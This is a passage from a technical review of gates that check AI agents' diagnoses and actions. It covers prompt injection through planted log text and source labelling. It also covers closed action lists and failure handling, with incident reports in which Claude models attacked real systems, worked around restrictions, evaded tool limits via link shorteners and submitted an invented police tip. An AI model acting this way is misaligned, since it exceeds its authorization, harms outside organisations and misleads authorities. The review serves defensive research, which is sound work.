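A gate can keep outsiders' text but give it less weight. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an agent that investigates intruders who touch a decoy storage folder. The software groups events into sessions using only the fields that the cloud provider fills, such as the identity and credential used, and not those that the client supplies, such as file names. Manivannan and Alharthi also specify that client-supplied text should be shortened and marked as data before the agent receives it, but they had not built or tested that part.

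The corresponding rule for a grounding check would be that a field outsiders can write to cannot support a cause by itself. The correct diagnosis of PROBE's port fault would pass because the targetPort value comes from the Kubernetes configuration, which visitors cannot edit. A diagnosis that blamed a network policy would fail if its only evidence were a sentence planted in nginx's log.

The label that identifies a record's source has to come from the software that collects the record, since an attacker can write a false source into the text. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study of a check that trusted sources named in the text. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They recommend attaching the label when a tool returns its result and storing it where the agent cannot change it.

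Labels also have to be kept when evidence is summarized. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of systems that merge an agent's stored notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of system and model, the merged note kept a claim but lost its source's limits on how the claim could be used. PROBE merges findings into evidence records and can have a model describe errors, so both steps would have to preserve the labels. Giving each merged record the lowest trust level of any of its parts would be safe, but one visitor's text could then make the port mismatch in the same record unusable. Labeling each claim separately avoids this.

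Software cannot reliably reconstruct lost source labels by comparing texts. *AGATE* (2026), a defense that tracks where the material in an agent's actions came from, had difficulty when an agent rewrote a value or had a legitimate reason to reuse untrusted content.

### Requiring sources to agree

An attacker who can write to one source may not control another, so a gate can require two sources to support the same cause. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) applies this idea to agents that act on screenshots and web pages. Separate checkers must confirm each fact that an action depends on, and, as in *OperAItor*, the model's own statements do not count. If two checkers' errors are independent, the probability that both wrongly confirm a fact is the product of their individual probabilities, or 1% if each does so 10% of the time. This calculation fails if one attacker controls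 the input to both checkers. In the paper's tests, 40% of attacks that planted a false belief passed the gate when it did not compare sources. When it did, the agent took no unsafe action in 200 tasks.

An invented example shows the drawbacks of such a rule. Three sources can indicate that a shop's database is failing: the web server's log, the database's own connection count, and a probe that places test orders. Each uncompromised source detects 80% of real failures and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the database is healthy, with errors independent of the other sources. An attacker has compromised the log and can make it show a false failure or hide a real one. The table shows how often the gate accepts the diagnosis that the database is failing.

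| Situation | Any one source is enough | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure, all sources honest | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| No failure, all sources honest | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| No failure, attacker plants one in the log | 100% | 9.8% |
| Real failure, attacker hides it from the log | 96.0% | 64.0% |

The planted failure always passes the "any one" rule, but it passes the "two of three" rule only if at least one of the two untampered sources raises a false alarm at the same time, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. However, the stricter rule misses more real failures. With no attacker involved, it accepts 896 out of 1,000, compared with 992 under the "any one" rule. It also makes real failures easier to hide. If the attacker removes a failure from the log, both remaining sources must detect it, so the gate misses 36% of real failures, compared with 4% under the "any one"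 rule.

The gate can recover some of the lost alerts by treating a single report as a reason to run another check. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes something similar for monitoring agents. When sources conflict and no rule determines which one to trust, the monitor records the conflict and marks the result as unknown. The proposal also distinguishes an event that a working sensor did not observe from one that no sensor could have observed, and treats neither case as proof that the event did not happen. The design is conceptual, and the paper reports no measurements.

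Brömme also warns that separate sources are not necessarily independent. If the shop calculated its connection count from the web server's log, the attacker would control two of the three sources and the planted failure would pass the gate every time. The attacks by Pasquini and colleagues show a subtler version of the problem. The same requests planted text in the logs and raised the error count, so both sources would have indicated that the service was in trouble, but only the text supported the false cause. The gate therefore has to require agreement on the cause, because an attacker can too easily produce agreement that a problem exists.

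Many records can also come from one source. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests checking whether a single customer or access key accounts for most of them, for example 90% of a tool's reported failures.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the action

Even with these defenses, an agent will sometimes read hostile text and treat it as true. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that limits what such text can control. CXI marks some fields of a tool call as protected, including the tool, operation, target and approval status. It does not let text that an outsider could have written determine those fields or whether the call happens. Such text can still appear in a comment as quoted data.

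Trusted software can make narrow exceptions. It may take the path of a failing file from a build log once it has checked the path, but it cannot treat a change as approved because the same log says so. For the port fault, the software could accept the name "user-service" from nginx's log as a target after checking it against the list of services, but it could not accept "remove the network policy" from that log as the operation.

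CXI is an action gate that mainly strengthens the scope check. In 192 constructed cases, a check of the format alone let an unauthorized action through every time, so a complete form is little evidence that an action is authorized. CXI let none through and still admitted the legitimate actions.

In 400 further tasks on code repositories, no unauthorized action got past the gate, and the agents safely completed 231. Of the other 169 attempts, 73 produced output that the software could not read, 61 never received authorization for their effects, and 35 ran but did not solve the task. Some of those 61 may have been blocked wrongly.

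The rules are hard to write. An audit of CXI's own policies found 18 gaps, half of them serious, which Santos-Grueiro then closed. The rules are also strict for a repair agent, because CXI counts a choice as untrusted if untrusted text influenced it, even if the chosen value comes from an approved list. An agent that reads logs to decide what to repair would need an exception for nearly every decision.

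### Choosing from a closed list of commands

A short grant list is a simpler way to limit the damage. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) used one in a system for responding to security alerts, described in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. The model picks one of six intents (block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a prepared script) and supplies the argument, such as the address to block, but never writes a command.

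Fixed software then makes three checks. The intent must be on the list. Each argument must have the right form, so a request to block an address must contain a valid address. The command, which the software builds from a template, must use only approved programs and contain no characters that could add a second command. The system also limits the number of actions in each cycle and enforces a waiting period before repeating an action against the same target.

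Koutidis and colleagues simulated three attacks, using phi4, a small and old model with 14 billion parameters. The 54 alerts led to 41 proposed actions.

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 | All correctly blocked the attacker's address |
| Attacker opens a remote command line | 14 | 1 | Right intent, but the wrong target; the argument check would reject it |
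| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 | All blocked an address instead of disabling the account |

Of the 41 actions, 36 were correct, but all 36 came from the easiest case. In the other two cases, 28 alerts led to five actions, none of them correct. Every action waited for a person's approval and none ran, so the test shows what the rules would have allowed but not what effects the actions would have had.

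The system also includes a proxy, in which a language model screens the main model's input and output. It raised the share of hostile inputs caught from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Koutidis and colleagues took the hostile inputs from public collections of harmful requests and embedded them in log entries. The result is therefore weak evidence about plausible false diagnoses, which mostly evaded detection in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues. A fixed filter that used no model caught all 50 inputs disguised with encodings or unusual characters, but its designers had built it for exactly those disguises.

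The closed list still works when the screening fails. An agent that believed a planted diagnosis could not carry out any of the three harmful remedies from the AIOpsLab attacks, which were to add a software source, return to an old version or weaken a security setting. None of these is among the intents, assuming that no prepared script does them. The list would also exclude many genuine repairs, including correcting targetPort. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that patches and rollbacks need either a longer list or a person's approval. A longer list could permit rollbacks only to versions that engineers have approved in advance, which would exclude the vulnerable ones.

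In the account case, the proposals to block four addresses passed every check because blocking an address was on the list of permitted actions and the addresses were valid. But the stolen account would have stayed active, and the attacker could have used it from another address. In the shop, a planted record could lead the agent to block the payment provider. That command would also be well formed and permitted, but customers would no longer be able to pay. Engineers could add a list of addresses that the agent may never block and make every other block expire after an hour. The expiry would limit the damage from a wrong block even if nobody noticed the false diagnosis.

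## Reports from deployed systems and incidents

Reports from working systems can show that a kind of failure happens outside a benchmark, or that a design fits into real operations. They are poor evidence of how often a failure happens, because people write up the runs that went wrong and seldom count the rest. They also can't show what a gate would have changed, because each incident happened only once. At most they support an argument about which rule would have applied, and that argument is too easy to make in hindsight, because anyone who knows how an incident ended can write a rule that would have stopped it.

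### PROBE's prototype at Microsoft

Microsoft handles service failures through its Incident Management (IcM) system. Its diagnosis agents collect alerts, service details, maps of service dependencies and records of past incidents, then propose a mitigation. When an agent fails, on-call engineers often read its trace, adjust the prompt and rerun the agent by hand. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that attaches PROBE to this workflow.

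At the start of a run, the prototype records the incident's context, the task, the available tools and the model. During the run, it records each model and tool call, the evidence retrieved, the agent's claims and checks, and any exceptions. At the end, it adds the final status and writes a report containing the evidence, the diagnosis and the gate's output.

PROBE can attach this report to the incident record for on-call engineers to read, or turn it into a hint for the agent's next attempt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that teams start with the incident record and add hints later.

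The gate does less in the first mode because the report includes both the diagnosis and the gate's output. An engineer can apparently read a diagnosis that the gate would have kept from the agent. This is useful if the report displays the rejection prominently, since the engineer can then check the diagnosis. Otherwise, an engineer in a hurry may act on a diagnosis the gate rejected.

The prototype is fail-open because Zhao and colleagues did not want a recovery aid to become another way for incident response to fail. If the agent's run crashes, PROBE tries to close the record properly so that the failed run still leaves evidence.

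The prototype showed that the parts can be connected without changing the agent. Its effect on live incidents was not measured, and PROBE's recovery rates all come from benchmarks. For a full deployment, Zhao and colleagues propose measuring whether the reports save engineers work, whether engineers accept the guidance, and whether the connection keeps working under production load. Acceptance is the weakest of these measures, because engineers may accept a wrong diagnosis that reads well. A deployment could also count how often the gate refuses a diagnosis, which the benchmark study did not report.

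### When the gate itself is down

A guidance gate can fail open safely only if the software drops the advice and lets the agent carry on without it. If the gate crashes and the software instead forwards the raw diagnosis, the agent gets unchecked advice.

An action gate offers protection only if it fails closed, meaning that no commands run while the gate is unavailable. If commands still run during an outage, they go unchecked, and an attacker may be able to cause an outage on purpose. The drawback of failing closed is that a network failure in the shop could cut off both the checkout and the gate, leaving the agent unable to repair anything. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the gate independent of the services that the agent repairs, and by keeping a way to make repairs manually.

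Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, describe an action gate that, almost by construction, blocks actions when it fails. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, many instruments run their measurements through a queue server with a single slot for operations that move hardware. When an agent asks to read a motor's position, the server does this in the background. A request to move the motor needs the slot, so the server refuses it if a scan is already running. If the server is unreachable, the request fails because the agent's tool has no other connection to the hardware.

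Du and colleagues state two limits. First, the server cannot see commands that reach the hardware by another route, such as an operator moving a motor by hand, so its protection depends on every command passing through it. Second, the tool fails closed against collisions with a running scan but has no approval step, so a request to move a motor takes effect at once when no scan is running. Its designers left approval to the software that runs the agent, where the operator can see it, and they warn that an agent connected without that step will move hardware with no review.

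Osprey, a platform for agents that work on particle accelerators, puts its gate between the tool calls and the hardware. The gate filters commands and checks their scope, limits and authorization. Several accelerators use the platform, so a gate there can at least work with real equipment.

### Read-only diagnosis and separate records

Du and colleagues recommend a simpler boundary for the networks and computers that support the instruments. The agent investigates with read-only access and reports either a cause the evidence supports or the next useful test, and an administrator remains responsible for any change. Ordinary access permissions can enforce this without a gate that interprets diagnoses.

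Some diagnostic work at the accelerator facility only requires an agent to read data. In one case, the agent searched two years of archived data for beam position monitors that had dropped out, separated brief glitches from real faults, and listed the worst units for repair at the next maintenance period. But to trace an unwanted 60 Hz motion in the beam, the agent had to configure and trigger a new recording before it found one power supply that stood out. A permission system for such work needs to allow some commands that collect data while forbidding repairs.

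Du and colleagues also recommend keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorized execution and the verified recovery. For PROBE's port fault, the four records might be:

- Diagnosis: targetPort does not match the port that user-service listens on.
- Proposed change: set targetPort to 9090.
- Authorized execution: the service's owner approved that change, and the agent made it.
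- Verified recovery: a new registration request succeeded.

If the only record reads "port fixed", nobody can tell later whether the registration path was tested. As Du and colleagues write, "command completion alone does not demonstrate recovery". Separate records would also supply some of the numbers that incident reports lack, such as how many approved changes did not restore the service and how many refused proposals had a diagnosis that later turned out to be right.

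Their evidence rules are stricter than PROBE's in one useful way. The workflow must distinguish a search that found nothing from one that could not run because the instrument was missing, access was restricted or collection failed. An empty error log then counts as evidence of health only if logging was working. In the shop, this would prevent a diagnosis of "no database errors" when the database had frozen and stopped writing its log.

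Du and colleagues offer recommendations and say they are not reporting on a facility-wide autonomous operation. Their example of an investigation into stalled data transfers is hypothetical.

### Validators on IBM's CUGA agent

Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFixer*, describe fifteen validators for CUGA, an IBM system in which several agents work together on business tasks. Four use fixed rules, according to the paper's list of tools, although the introduction gives the number as three. One of the four compares the details in an agent's output with those in its input, which is the closest to a grounding check. The others look for strange characters, runaway repetition and invalid Python code. The remaining eleven validators are model judges, which assess, for example, whether the agent's reasoning fits its action.

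The validators examine logs after a run, so they don't block anything. Mulian and colleagues applied them to 24 AppWorld tasks, which CUGA attempted with three models that are now old. GPT-4o solved 14 tasks, Mistral Medium 10 and Llama 4 Maverick 8. The validators reported problems at rates of 64% to 88%, but many were minor and did not cause a failure.

These validators are too sensitive to work well as a gate. With GPT-4o, CUGA made about 25 model calls per task, so a gate that blocked every flagged call would interrupt nearly every task, including the 14 that succeeded. The validators can still help engineers find weak prompts, because a false alarm then takes a few minutes to read and doesn't block an action.

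The engineers used the findings to revise CUGA's prompts, for instance by correcting examples that contradicted the instructions and making variable names consistent. They then tested the revised prompts on 204 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of work on realistic websites. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 47% to 52% for GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% for Llama and from 35% to 42% for Mistral. Across the three models, the changes turned 30 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. The improvement seems real, but the engineers might have achieved some of it by revising the prompts without the validators.

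A model may diagnose a failure better when it also sees a successful run of the same task. Mulian and colleagues took 26 pairs of runs in which one model solved a task and another failed it. They asked GPT-4o to explain each failure, first from the failed run alone and then from both runs. They judged the second explanation better in 12 pairs and about equal in 14. In one pair, the first explanation was that an agent had not produced a valid final answer, which was true but useless. The second was that another agent had rounded a number of days incorrectly. Both explanations would pass PROBE's grounding check.

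Badly formatted output, the kind of fault that rules catch best, accounted for about 38% of task failures in IBM's production systems. IBM responded by making its CUGA software more tolerant, so that when strict parsing fails, it uses looser methods to infer the intended structure. This saves runs that a strict gate would have stopped, but it can also change the content. The parser in Wahi's system, for example, filled in missing ratings with a default score.

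### A register of failures in a clinical system

In February and March 2026, developers kept a register of failures in a system that drafts care plans for pharmacists. Several language models work in sequence. One writes the plan, another audits it against regulations, and a third looks for objections. All the patients are synthetic, so the register shows how such software fails but not how it affects real patients.

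The register has 31 entries, of which 21 are marked closed. An entry is defined as closed when a validated deterministic gate prevents the failure from recurring, but according to the register's notes, only 16 of the 21 have a gate that runs during operation. Two of the others were artefacts of the test cases, and the developers fixed the other three by repairing the search, the document collection or a parser. Of the ten entries not marked closed, five are open, three are deferred, one is rejected and one became a planned feature.

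| Failure | Gate | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A model gave the same patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another | Software calculates the age from the date of birth | The age was the same in every run |
| A patient with a toxic level of digoxin, a heart drug, received a routine urgency rating | A toxic level with matching symptoms always gets the highest rating | The gate raised the rating every time, including the 37.5% of runs in which the objecting model agreed with the plan |
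| A model commented on a revision request instead of revising, and its reply overwrote an approved plan of 67,000 characters | Software restores the old draft if a revision is less than half as long | The gate has never had to act |

The digoxin case is the best evidence in the register for fixed rules. The objecting model's verdict changed from run to run on the same patient, and the gate removed the effect of that variation. But the rule covers only digoxin and warfarin.

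A gate also has to be connected to the rest of the system. The developers had written the function that calculates age, but for a while nothing else used its result. In another case, a parser in the checking software added its own technical warnings to the list of clinical violations. The next component treated them as faults in the plan and ordered a revision. The model refused because there was nothing to revise, and its refusal replaced an approved plan of more than 91,000 characters. This false block did much more harm than a delay would have.

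The system's citation gate resembles a grounding check. It compared 117 quotations with the retrieved evidence and found no problem with 74. It corrected 29 by trimming them or removing the quotation marks, and flagged 14 as coming from a different source than the one cited. It found no invented quotations, but it classes a sentence as a paraphrase rather than an invention if at least 70% of the words match. "Do not give with amiodarone" and "give with amiodarone" could therefore both pass when checked against the same record.

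The rules did not replace the models. When the developers calculated the urgency rating without the objecting model's verdict, it was the same for two of the four main test patients and lower for the other two. One of those two had laboratory results that were 24 days old and was due for a higher dose, and no rule covered that combination. The developers recorded both gaps as open.

They also tested their gates mostly on the four patients whose cases had exposed many of the failures, so a pass shows that the known failure did not recur but gives little evidence of how the gates would perform on new patients.

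### Security tests connected to the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. One evaluation partner had built all the tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released models.

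The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but perhaps not why they attacked them. When Anthropic edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to their assigned exercise and in some cases tried to stop. On this account, both the configuration and the model were at fault.

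The grounding check might have failed here because the claim that the targets were simulated came from the task instructions, which a gate would normally accept, and the instructions were wrong. A stricter gate could have required a network observation, such as a target address inside the exercise's own range. A scope rule with a list of permitted addresses would have been simpler. The actionability check would have made no difference, since an attack can have a clear target and operation and a test of success.

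Working network isolation would have made all of these rules unnecessary. The partner had apparently intended to isolate the models but got it wrong, so a rule that tests the isolation would be more useful. Before each run, software could try to reach an outside address and start the model only if the attempt fails.

The incidents also show how long harm can go unnoticed without a gate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It identified a fourth, from January 2026, only after finding more transcripts in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, but the search found no other cases as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful failure rate, because the scan found no sign of internet access in about 98% of them.

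*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an action gate that Anthropic has since added, a classifier that looks for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier may recognise escape methods that no rule covers, but it can also miss some. Disconnecting the network blocks internet access without having to recognise an attempt.

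### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases from October's review, some on websites run by US government agencies. In the four groups of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

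The best-documented case is a false tip to the police, reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a form about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

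Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The website contained no description. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not prohibited submitting forms.

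The facts are largely undisputed. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit the tip very well, because there was no restriction to work around. The better explanation seems to be a gap in the instructions, combined with a model that would invent a witness.

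A scope check could have stopped the tip, but only if it was stricter than the instructions. An action gate that enforced Anthropic's list word for word might have let the form through, since a tip is not obviously destructive. A grant list that allowed only reading would have refused it. Blocking form submission in the browser would also have stopped it, using an ordinary permission that needs no judgement about the content. If the agent needed to submit some forms, a grounding check on the text could have caught the invented sighting, because no record supported it. PROBE's gate would not have applied, because there was no failed run or diagnosis.

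Fortune mentions a separate case in which the model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Better advice would probably not have helped if the model already had the information about where to stop. Only a block on the submission itself would have been reliable.

The other groups are harder for rules to catch. A gate that checks the address in a web request can follow a shortened link and judge the final destination. But a request that exploits a software flaw, or reaches paid data indirectly, may look like any other request to a permitted site, so none of the three checks would reliably detect it. Limiting the agent to a few approved sites would reduce the damage, but would also prevent a test on randomly selected pages. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its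 monitoring catches such behavior.
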